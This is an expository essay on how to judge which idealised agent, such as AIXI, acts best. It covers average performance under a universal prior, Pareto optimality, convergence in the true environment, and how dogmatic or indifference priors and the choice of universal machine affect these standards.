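# Optimality criteria for idealised agents: average performance and convergence in the true environment

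## What are idealised agents, and why is it hard to say which is best?

An idealised agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker with unlimited computing power that must act in an environment it does not know. Nobody can build such an agent, but researchers study it because any difficulty that remains without limits on computation lies in the problem itself. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a recipe for a combustion engine.

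Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pointed out that perfect chess becomes trivial with unlimited computation, but driving a car or surviving in nature does not, because even stating those problems precisely is a challenge. Deciding which idealised agent is best has turned out to be hard for the same reason.

### Actions, observations and rewards

At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess-playing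 agent, for example, might receive one only when a game ends. The theory usually rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that there are finitely many possible actions and observations.

A *history* is the full list of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. An *environment* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. The *true environment*, μ, is the one the agent is in.

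These definitions rule out very little. Textbook work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error, typically assumes that the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action, and often that the agent can get from any situation to any other. Here the whole history may matter, the agent may see only part of its environment, and it may enter a trap, a situation with low reward that no later action can undo. The one strong restriction is that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike grants that this fits chess, Go and video games but is often false of real machines, which are part of the world they act in.

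### Value and the effective horizon

Total reward is a poor way to compare policies, since over an infinite future the totals can be infinite. Discounting gets around this by making later rewards count for less. In the most common scheme, geometric discounting, a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ times as much as a reward now, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is then

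V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) × E[ rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … ]

where r is the reward at each step and E is the expectation, given h, over whatever is random in the policy and the environment. The factor 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1, so that a reward of 1 at every step for ever has value 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9. A policy that earns 0.5 at every step has value 0.5. A policy that earns nothing for five steps and 1 at every step afterwards has value 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so it is better. If the wait is seven steps instead of five, its value drops to about 0.48 and the first policy is better.

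The *effective horizon* is the number of future steps after which discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. If "negligible" means 1% of the total weight, the horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 steps for γ = 0.99. At 0.99, the agent in the example would accept a wait of up to 68 steps. Under some other discounting schemes, an agent plans further ahead as it ages. For instance, when step t has weight 1/t², the 1% horizon is roughly 99 times the number of steps the agent has already lived through. The horizon matters for learning because an experiment is worth making only if its benefits arrive before discounting makes them negligible.

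### Knowing the environment and having to learn it

For an agent that knows μ, the best policy is the one with the highest value in μ after every history. In principle, one can find it by working backwards. The agent starts at a step far beyond the effective horizon and, for every history that could lead there, chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It then moves back one step at a time to the present, choosing the best action given the later choices. A best policy always exists if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and observations, and the discount weights have a finite sum. Leike calls the problem of finding this policy planning, and its only difficulty is the amount of computation.

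An agent that has to learn cannot apply this definition, because it doesn't know μ. Nor can it look for a policy that is best for every μ, since there may be none. Suppose there are two environments, each with a left and a right button. In one, left always gives reward 1 and right gives 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. The best policy for either environment has value 1 there. But an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must make its first press without evidence. If it presses left, it loses the first reward in the environment where right is rewarded, so with γ = 0.9 its value there is at most 0.9. Now suppose that the first press also fixes the reward for all time. Pressing left then has value 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, pressing right has the opposite values, and tossing a coin has value one half in both.

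Which of these is better depends on how much weight each environment deserves, and the definitions so far don't determine that. Leike states the general problem as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment of a given class. He is deliberately vague about how to trade reward in some environments against reward in others.

### Weighing all computable environments

The agent considers a class of environments, and the theory usually assumes that this class includes the true one. When it does, the problem is called *realisable*. To make the assumption as weak as possible, Hutter used the class of all computable environments, roughly those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Leike argues that this class plausibly includes our world, since quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories and a finite physical system can hold only a finite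 amount of information.

To weigh so many environments, the agent needs a measure of how simple each one is, and the theory bases this measure on the length of computer programs. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given that machine's rules as a program, much as an ordinary computer runs software. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate the idea of simplicity with two thousand-digit numbers. One is random, so its shortest complete description is roughly the number itself, while the other can be fully described as "one thousand 9s in a row". The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal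 machine.

The choice of universal machine is a problem because it affects a string's complexity. For any string, someone could design a universal machine with that string built in, giving it a complexity of one bit. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological. They also note that a program for one universal machine will run on another if it comes with an interpreter, so the two machines' measures of complexity differ by at most a fixed number of bits for any object.

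A *universal prior* gives every computable environment a positive weight, with the weights summing to at most 1. The standard one gives an environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so each additional bit in the length of its shortest program halves its weight. Rathmanner and Hutter present this as reconciling Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data with Occam's preference for simple ones.

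The *universal mixture*, written ξ, is the average of all the environments under this weighting:

ξ(observations and rewards, given actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(observations and rewards, given actions)

where w(ν) is the weight of ν and the sum runs over the whole class. The mixture gives a probability for whatever might come next, so it is itself an environment in the sense defined above. Experience shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. If one environment gave probability 0.9 to what the agent has just observed and another gave it 0.3, the first gains on the second by a factor of three.

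AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the universal mixture ξ, so it does what the informed agent does, with ξ in place of the unknown μ. At each step AIXI considers every possible course of future actions, observations and rewards. It weights each course by the total weight of the programs that reproduce the history so far and would go on to produce that course. Then it works backwards as before, averaging over what the environment might return and maximising over its own possible actions. No program can carry this out exactly. Strictly speaking, AIXI is a family of agents, since every universal machine yields its own prior and therefore its own AIXI.

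### Why acting is harder than predicting

For pure prediction, the dependence on the machine does little harm. Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s uses the same kind of mixture, but without actions. Symbols arrive one at a time from an unknown source, and at each step the method predicts the symbol that is most probable under the mixture.

Suppose a deterministic program generates a sequence of zeros and ones. The probability that the mixture gives to the sequence so far starts at 1, and each mistake at least halves it, because the symbol that came had a probability of one half or less. But the mixture includes the true rule with weight 2^(−K), and the true rule gives the actual sequence probability 1, so the mixture's probability never falls below 2^(−K). There can therefore be at most K mistakes in the whole infinite sequence. For example, if the rule takes 1,000 bits to write down,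 there are at most 1,000 mistakes. For computable sources in general, Hutter proved in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that the number of errors is finite whenever it is finite for a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

Switching to another universal machine changes both K and the bound on errors by the same amount, which is at most the length of an interpreter. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that in this sense prediction works for any choice of machine. They also show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

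An agent differs from a forecaster in that it sees only the results of its own actions. A forecaster who predicts sunshine still sees the rain, and so can test every hypothesis about the weather every day, whatever the forecast was. Leike proves that, for a Bayesian agent such as AIXI, the estimated value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. There is generally no such guarantee for actions it does not take. If AIXI wrongly believes that some alternative is worse, it may never try it, and then nothing it observes will correct the belief.

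This is the tension between *exploration*, trying things to learn about them, and *exploitation*, collecting the reward the agent already knows how to get. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built a small version of it on a grid of tiles. Some tiles look exactly like empty ones but pay out a reward with a probability that differs from tile to tile. An agent that has found one must decide whether to stay or spend time looking for a better one.

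AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it explores when the information is likely to raise its later reward, and stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. For example, an agent might choose between two slot machines. It knows that machine A pays 0.5 every time. Machine B pays either 1 every time or nothing ever, and the agent assigns probability p to B paying 1. With γ = 0.9 again, staying with A has value 0.5. Trying B once, and going back to A if it pays nothing, has value p + 0.45 × (1 − p), which exceeds 0.5 only if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. With γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 1%, because a more patient agent has longer to profit from what it learns.

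An agent below the threshold never plays B. Playing A gives the agent no information about B, so p never changes. If B is in fact the generous machine, the agent forever earns half of what it could have earned at every step. Yet it made no error of calculation, since by its own beliefs trying B was never worth the expected loss.

### Hutter's question

Hutter (2009) wrote in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that the major problem was less to prove AIXI optimal than to find a "sufficiently strong but still satisfiable optimality notion". Requiring the highest value in every environment is too strong, because no policy can achieve it, as the two buttons show. Pareto optimality is too weak. It requires only that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and Leike shows that every policy meets this requirement in the class of all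 computable environments.

Hutter also considered accepting AIXI as optimal by construction, which he called an "easy way out". Theorems that compare AIXI with an agent that knows μ would then measure only how much harder it is to act without knowing μ. But eight years later, Aslanides and colleagues still listed finding a relevant, objective and general optimality criterion among the field's open questions. Kim and Lee (2026) introduced a new kind of universal agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* and proved it close to optimal by two separate standards.

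The two main standards for judging which agent is best are average performance and convergence in the true environment. The first averages a policy's value over all computable environments under a universal prior. This average is called Legg–Hutter intelligence, and AIXI maximises it by definition. The second, asymptotic optimality, requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value attainable from its current position to shrink to zero over time in every environment in the class. An agent that never tries machine B can be the best possible on average over its beliefs and still fail the second standard, because in the environment where B pays 1 the gap stays at one half forever.

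## What does it mean to do best on average over all computable environments?

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares this with rival definitions, such as Wang's, which defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter's definition fits AIXI, but Wang's does not, because AIXI has unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter's definition can be written as a formula by taking "goals" to mean rewards and "a wide range of environments" to mean all computable environments.

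The *Legg–Hutter intelligence* of a policy π is the weighted sum of its values in all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

Here w(ν) is the weight of environment ν under a universal prior, and V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν from the first step, when the history is empty. Legg and Hutter's original version had no explicit discounting. Leike and Hutter use the discounted version above in their theorems.

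Every policy scores strictly between 0 and 1, because one computable environment gives a reward of 1 at every step whatever the agent does, and another always gives 0. A policy that minimises expected reward in the universal mixture gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter note that scoring this low is as hard as scoring as high as AIXI, since such a minimiser could be turned into a maximiser by inverting the rewards it receives.

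### One standard with three names

There are two ways to average a policy's performance over environments, and both give the same number. We can work out the policy's value in each environment and average the values, or we can average the environments themselves into the universal mixture ξ and work out the policy's value there.

To see why, take one possible course of events, meaning a list of actions, observations and rewards that runs far beyond the effective horizon. When π acts in ν, the probability of this course is a product of two factors: the probability that π picks these actions, and the probability that ν responds to them with these observations and rewards. The policy's factor is the same in every environment, because the policy sees only the history. Averaging over environments therefore changes only the environment's factor, and the average of that factor is, by definition,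 the probability that ξ gives. Multiplying each course's probability by its discounted reward and adding everything up gives

Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) called this property linearity. It also holds after any history, provided the weights are updated on that history by Bayes' rule. So when AIXI maximises value in the mixture at step 1,000, it is still maximising an average over environments, with weights that reflect what it has seen.

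Linearity makes three standards in the literature equivalent. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if it has the highest value in the mixture. It has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence if it has the highest weighted sum of values, which by linearity equals its value in the mixture. It is *balanced Pareto optimal*, in Hutter's term, if no rival policy gains more in some environments than it loses in others, with each gain and loss multiplied by the environment's weight. This is the same inequality rearranged. Bayes-optimality as usually stated is slightly stricter, because it also requires the best choice after histories that the policy itself would never produce, which don't affect a score taken from the start. AIXI meets all three standards by construction.

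To see how this standard ranks policies, suppose there are only three environments, X, Y and Z, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A specialist policy is perfect in X and useless in the other two, while a generalist policy does fairly well in all three.

| | X (weight 1/2) | Y (weight 1/4) | Z (weight 1/4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

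The generalist has the higher average, even though X is the most likely environment and the specialist is the best possible policy for it. Acting as if the most probable environment were the true one is therefore different from maximising the average, and here it does worse. In Hutter's terms, switching from the generalist to the specialist gains 0.4 in X, which adds 0.2 to the average after weighting by probability, but loses 0.8 in Y and 0.4 in Z, which together subtract 0.3.

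Evidence can reverse this ranking. Let p be the current weight of X, with Y and Z sharing the rest equally, and suppose the table still gives the values from here on. The specialist then scores p. The generalist scores 0.6 whatever p is, because it scores 0.6 in X and averages 0.6 over Y and Z. The specialist therefore becomes the better choice once observations raise the weight of X above 0.6.

No agent can do better on average than one that is told which environment it is in. Hutter proved in general that the highest value in the mixture is never more than the weighted average of the highest values in the separate environments. In the two-button problem from the previous section, with both environments weighted 1/2 and γ at 0.9, an informed agent scores 1. An uninformed agent scores at most 0.95, or at most 0.5 if the first press fixes the reward permanently. This gap is not a fault by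 the average standard, because no policy can close it.

Hutter also bounded how far another agent can outperform AIXI in a single environment. If the agent does worse than AIXI in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most its loss in the first multiplied by the ratio of the first environment's weight to the other's. With the usual weights, that ratio is 1,024 when the other environment's shortest program is ten bits longer. For the agent to beat AIXI by 0.5 there, the bound requires a loss of only about 0.0005 in the simpler environment. When the program is thirty bits longer, the required loss is less than a billionth. Doing best on average is therefore a strong guarantee in simple environments but a very weak one in any particular complicated environment.

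### Why an average might be the right thing to maximise

AIXI's optimality follows from the definition, so everything depends on whether the definition rewards the right behaviour. Three features speak for it.

Average performance includes early rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half of the total weight. An agent that earns nothing for its first thousand steps and behaves perfectly from then on has a value below 0.0001 in every environment. The same agent would fully meet a standard that depends only on eventual behaviour.

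This strength comes with a weakness, because late behaviour hardly affects the score. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can score as close to AIXI as one likes, even though AIXI itself is not computable. Such a policy stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and does anything at all afterwards. With γ = 0.9, a table for 44 steps is enough to score within 0.01 of AIXI, even if the policy repeats one pointless action for ever from step 45. The policy is computable because the table is finite, but if the environment can respond in two ways at each step, the table needs about 18 trillion entries, and no general method exists for working out what they should be.

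The standard also counts the reward lost while exploring. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99. Of 100 others, one always pays 1 and the rest never pay, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Staying with the known machine has value 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.99 that tries the others one by one until it finds the good machine has an average value of only about 0.63. Stopping the search early and going back doesn't help, and even a single try lowers the value to 0.98. So the policy that is best on average never searches. It gives up 0.01 at every step, for ever, because searching would lose far more reward than it gained. This seems clearly right for an agent that cares about its next few hundred rewards, yet the policy fails any standard that requires the gap between its value and the best possible value to vanish.

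An agent that maximises average performance treats dangers the same way, without a separate rule for caution. Suppose it earns 0.5 at every step and has never pulled a certain lever. With probability p, pulling the lever raises the reward to 1 for ever. With probability q, it leads into a trap where the reward is 0 for ever. Otherwise nothing changes. Pulling the lever has value p + 0.5 × (1 − p − q), which is more than 0.5 exactly when p is greater than q. The agent therefore pulls the lever if the improvement is more likely than the trap and leaves it alone if the trap is more likely.

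All of these verdicts depend on the probabilities the prior assigns. If the prior exaggerates the danger of the lever, the agent will leave it alone for no good reason, and maximising the average will not correct the mistake.

### What AIXI learns, and what it need not learn

Some mistakes do correct themselves. The theorem behind AIXI's ever better estimate of its own value is called *on-policy value convergence*. It covers any policy π that an agent follows in a true environment μ belonging to its class: with probability 1, the difference

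V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

goes to zero as the history h grows.

The proof starts in the same way as the bound on prediction mistakes. Since ξ contains μ with some positive weight w(μ), it gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability. If w(μ) is 1/1000, an event with true probability 1/2 has a prior probability of at least 1/2000. By a classical theorem of probability theory, it follows that, with probability 1, the agent's probabilities for the whole future under π approach the true ones, for all events at once. A value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so if the two sets of probabilities differ by at most 0.01 on every event, the two values also differ by at most 0.01.

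The theorem can hold even if the agent never identifies μ. Take the agent from the previous section that never plays machine B, and suppose it gives a 5% probability to B being generous, which it is. The agent correctly predicts that its own policy will earn 0.5, but it estimates the value of always playing B at 0.05, when the true value is 1. This error of 0.95 never shrinks, although a single play of B would remove it.

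Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would nevertheless converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on agents that learn alongside other agents, reports that this is false in general, because under some priors AIXI never converges. Hutter did prove that the Bayes-optimal policy converges in any class of environments where some policy can, but no policy can do so across all computable environments.

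### Why Pareto optimality does not help

Averaging over environments requires weights, and people can disagree about which weights to use, so a standard that needs no weights would be better. Pareto optimality appears to be one. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

Hutter gave a short proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal. If another agent did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, its weighted average would be higher than AIXI's, because every environment has a positive weight. But AIXI has the highest possible weighted average, so no such agent exists. Hutter considered Pareto optimality necessary for an optimal agent, and balanced Pareto optimality more demanding.

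Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments every policy passes. Their argument goes as follows.

1. Take any policy π, however foolish, and suppose that it is not Pareto optimal. Then some rival does at least as well as π in every environment and strictly better in at least one.
2. Since the two policies earn different rewards somewhere, there must be a history that both can produce and after which they choose different actions. Take a shortest history at which they part in this way.
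3. Now build a new environment. It first returns exactly the observations and rewards in that history, whatever the agent does. Then it looks at the agent's next action. If this is the action that π would take, the environment pays 1 for ever, and otherwise it pays 0 for ever.
4. In this environment, both policies earn the same rewards until they part. From then on π earns 1 at every step and the rival earns nothing, so π has the higher value. If they part after ten steps and γ is 0.9, the difference is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.
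5. The new environment is computable, because a program for it needs only a finite list of observations and rewards and one action. This is true even if π itself is not computable. So the environment belongs to the class, and the rival does worse there than π, which contradicts step 1.

Leike and Hutter call such constructions "buddy environments", since each rewards one policy and punishes its competitor. Every policy has a buddy environment against every rival, so even an agent that ignores all its observations and always takes the same action is Pareto optimal, as is the policy that minimises expected reward. A smaller class of environments doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the environment in the proof is simple, with finitely many internal states. Pareto optimality can exclude policies only if the class lacks these environments. For instance, if the class contains only an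 environment where the left button gives reward and the right one doesn't, then always pressing right is not Pareto optimal.

The proof also shows why the average avoids this problem. A single environment, however contrived, can be enough to make a policy Pareto optimal, but it affects the average only in proportion to its weight. If a buddy environment takes 50 bits to describe, its weight is 2⁻⁵⁰, so it adds less than 10⁻¹⁵ to any policy's score, which is too little to make up for foolish behaviour elsewhere. The average can distinguish between policies because of these weights, although they also make the standard open to dispute.

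### How researchers use the measure in 2026

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use Legg–Hutter intelligence as a scale for real and future machines. They place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), much further up, would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. AIXI is at the top of the scale. Since the scale is continuous, they see no need for exact thresholds. They say they don't use the score literally, and nobody could, because neither the score nor AIXI is computable.

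They point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, not with the finished model. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. Even then, a more specialised algorithm may perform better on a particular set of benchmarks, as the specialist did in environment X. AIXI is certain to overtake it only as the set of tasks grows towards all computable ones.

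The measure gives a precise sense in which no agent could be more generally intelligent than AIXI, but it does not establish how far below that upper bound a given system is, or how fast a system could approach it. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computation. However, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence.

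One can also question whether this is the right average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that gives simpler environments more weight. Linearity holds for any weights, so someone who distrusts the preference for simplicity could use other weights and keep the whole argument of this section, but would get a different best agent.

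Genewein and colleagues themselves raise the related worry that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for building systems that are useful in ours. One remedy would be to count only tasks of current or future human interest, but they warn that this hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. As a softer alternative, they suggest choosing a different universal Turing machine, which shifts weight between environments without excluding any. They concede that this choice may matter in practice, though theorists often treat it as harmless.

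## How far does the average depend on the choice of prior?

In most of algorithmic information theory, the choice of universal machine hardly matters. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's practice of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Solomonoff's prediction method fits this practice. Changing the machine shifts the bound on its mistakes by a fixed amount, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that the priors from different machines converge as data accumulate.

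Mathematicians call such a result an invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI cannot have one, because a badly chosen prior can make it behave badly for ever.

The proofs use the fact that a universal prior needs only positive weights, which can be arbitrarily small. If we shrink every weight in a universal prior to a thousandth of its value and give the remaining 0.999 to a single environment of our choice, the prior is still universal. This does little harm to a forecaster, because a factor of a thousand is about ten bits and allows at most ten more mistakes on a deterministic sequence, but an agent may never recover from it.

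### A prior that makes every policy equally good

The *indifference prior* is the simpler of the two main constructions. It applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, meaning that rewards after some step m have no weight. Suppose the agent has two actions, left and right. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine on which every program must begin with a key of m bits. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps left and right at the corresponding step before passing the action to the environment that the rest of the program describes. All keys have the same length, so they get equal weight, as if a fair coin toss decided each swap.

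For a lifetime of ten steps there are 1,024 keys. Whatever ten actions the agent chooses, the environment behind the wiring receives each of the 1,024 possible sequences with equal probability. The agent can't learn the wiring, because each bit of the key is independent of the others. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward in the mixture and is Bayes-optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

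The indifference prior's keys end at step m, so the machine does not make an agent with a longer lifetime indifferent. The machine also has no program of m bits or fewer, which would hurt a forecaster too, because a bound of K mistakes guarantees nothing about the first m predictions when K is larger than m. The indifference prior is therefore weak evidence that acting is more vulnerable to a bad machine than predicting is, and the second construction is much stronger.

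### A prior that enforces any policy

The *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. Leike and Hutter call it dogmatic because the agent conforms to an arbitrary ideology for fear of going to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever.

1. Pick a computable policy π, for example doing nothing at every step, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ.
2. Define a threat environment. As long as the agent takes the actions that π would take, this environment returns observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives. From the first other action onwards, it pays 0 for ever.
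3. Choose a small number ε. Give the threat environment weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2, and add them up. Every environment keeps some positive weight through ξ, so the new mixture is universal.

If ε = 0.1, the two weights are 0.5 and 0.05, so the threat has 1/1.1, or about 0.909, of their combined weight, and ξ has the remaining 0.091.

Suppose the agent has obeyed π for a thousand steps. The threat environment and ξ gave the same probability to everything the agent saw, so Bayes' rule has multiplied both weights by the same factor. The shares are still 0.909 and 0.091, and they will stay there as long as the agent obeys. To refute the threat, the agent would have to disobey. A single act of disobedience followed by any reward above 0 would be enough, because the threat environment gives such a reward probability zero.

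The agent has no reason to deviate from π. If it follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so the value of π equals its value under ξ. If it deviates, the threat contributes nothing and ξ contributes at most 0.091 × 1 = 0.091. The agent therefore follows π whenever it values π above 0.1.

The agent can deviate from π only when it expects almost no reward from following it, because it then has little reward to lose. One reader pointed out online that this may not be much of a safeguard. If ε is tiny, an operator who wants to make the agent abandon π by punishing it would have to withhold reward almost perfectly, and an occasional accidental reward could be enough to keep the agent following π.

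Leike later reworked the proof to use a separate threat for each environment. With ε = 0.1, 90% of each environment's weight goes to a copy of that environment that punishes disobedience. This version also covers classes of environments that don't contain their own mixture.

A forecasting task perhaps shows the effect of the dogmatic prior most clearly. The agent predicts a sequence of zeros and ones and earns 1 for each correct bit. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the rest wrong. With γ = 0.9, the value of π never falls below about 0.30, so once the agent's estimates of it are accurate, they stay well above 0.1. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π then earns a third of the available reward, less than the half it would earn by tossing a coin.

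The agent in this example can learn the sequence as well as Solomonoff's method can, because there are only two possible bits and every failure reveals the right one. It still gives the wrong answer because it believes that it would lose all future reward by giving the right one.

With slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any machine that pays something on average, and in other environments it can keep AIXI repeating any loop with nonzero reward. Leike and Hutter stress that this is a problem for Bayesian agents in general. The exceptions Leike gives are classes of environments in which some policy can still converge to optimal behaviour after any history, which rules out permanent punishment.

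### What happens to Legg–Hutter scores

The Legg–Hutter scale depends on a prior, and so does AIXI. Nothing forces the two priors to be the same.

Suppose the scale uses an ordinary prior and AIXI uses a dogmatic one. Leike and Hutter choose a number of steps after which the remaining rewards contribute little to the value, then an ε below every value that π could have during those steps. AIXI copies π throughout those steps, so its value in any environment is almost equal to that of π. Computable policies can score as close to the minimum as to the maximum. If π scores close to the minimum, AIXI does too, although no agent is more intelligent when measured with AIXI's own prior.

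If the intelligence measure uses the dogmatic prior instead, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, under some universal prior, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behaviour possible. When the lifetime is finite, the policy need not even be computable, because for every deterministic policy, some universal prior makes its actions the only optimal ones.

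It is even easier to choose a prior that puts AIXI near the bottom of the scale. We can define an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and reward 1 forever if it starts with any other. If the prior gives this environment weight 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The same argument works against any deterministic agent, so I would count it as evidence against the scale rather than against AIXI.

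It also means the scale measures very little, because no deterministic policy can score between 0.01 and 0.99, and a single action determines whether a policy scores above or below that gap.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already made the general point that, with a suitable machine, an agent's score depends almost entirely on its value in one environment the designer chooses. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved something close to a converse. Under weak technical conditions, every measure that averages performance over environments equals, up to a constant factor, performance in some single environment, so choosing a prior in effect means choosing that environment.

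Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because average performance depends on the prior, and although Pareto optimality does not, every policy is Pareto optimal. Leike contrasts this with Hutter's 2005 statement that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. But the theorems prove only that ruinous priors exist, and leave open whether an ordinary prior would do any harm.

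### Can a natural machine rule out bad priors?

Nobody would choose a dogmatic machine on purpose, and several people in the online discussion suspected that any ordinary programming language, such as C++, would avoid the problem if nothing strange were added to it. They admitted that this was instinct and that they had no proof. A proof would need a definition of a "natural" machine, and attempts to find one have had little success.

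One candidate is the length of a compiler, the code that lets one machine run another's programs. A strange machine might need a long compiler in at least one direction. Leike gives upper bounds on this length for three bad machines. In the table, U is an ordinary reference machine and K(U) is the length of its own description.

| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on U | Bits to run U on the bad machine |
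|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

For a lifetime of a million steps, the bound for the indifference prior is a million bits, so requiring short compilers could plausibly exclude it. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. With ε = 0.1, four bits are enough to run U on the bad machine. In the other direction, the only bits specific to the dogma are those describing π and ε, and "do nothing" has a very short description. A rule strict enough to exclude this machine would exclude many harmless ones too. Leike and Hutter add that the test presupposes a reference machine, so it only shifts the choice to that machine.

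The Gödel prior in the last row affects AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI that runs only programs whose reported values it can verify by proof. The bad machine copies U's outputs, but at each step it first spends some time looking for a contradiction in arithmetic, and it would output an impossible value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, it never finds one and its outputs are identical to U's. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot verify any program and has nothing to run.

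In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He started with an ordinary machine and a modified copy of it. The copy prints one particular string of a million random bits when its input is 0, and when its input starts with 1 it runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The copy can imitate the ordinary machine with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the copy.

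Müller proposed letting machines imitate one another at random. A universal machine fed random bits will start to behave like one machine after another. If this random walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, machines that are hard to imitate would turn up rarely, and the frequencies could serve as weights that nobody had to choose.

Müller proved that the walk never settles into stable frequencies. There is an endless chain of universal machines, each of which emulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can move down the chain and never return. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but relabelling all the outputs gives another set that is just as good. For instance, a description of a gas could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and its complexity may change with the order. He concludes that every attempt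 to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason. This is a strong argument against a *unique* natural machine, but a weaker one against excluding the worst machines, which is all that AIXI would need.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to use the universal machine with the fewest states. This would settle the choice once everyone agreed on a format for machines, but no theorem shows that the resulting prior wouldn't be dogmatic.

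Requiring the prior to be symmetric has been more productive. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical test from random programs in a language with eight symbols. They accepted that no universal machine is canonical. A machine resembling Lisp, for example, would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists. But they used the first bit of each program to set whether the sign of all rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

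Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, turn this device into a theorem and offer it as one answer to what makes a good universal machine. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and show how to modify a universal machine so that every environment has a twin with reversed rewards and equally short programs. Any agent that ignores its rewards then scores exactly 0, because its scores in each environment and its twin cancel, so an agent that does nothing can no longer score near the top of the scale.

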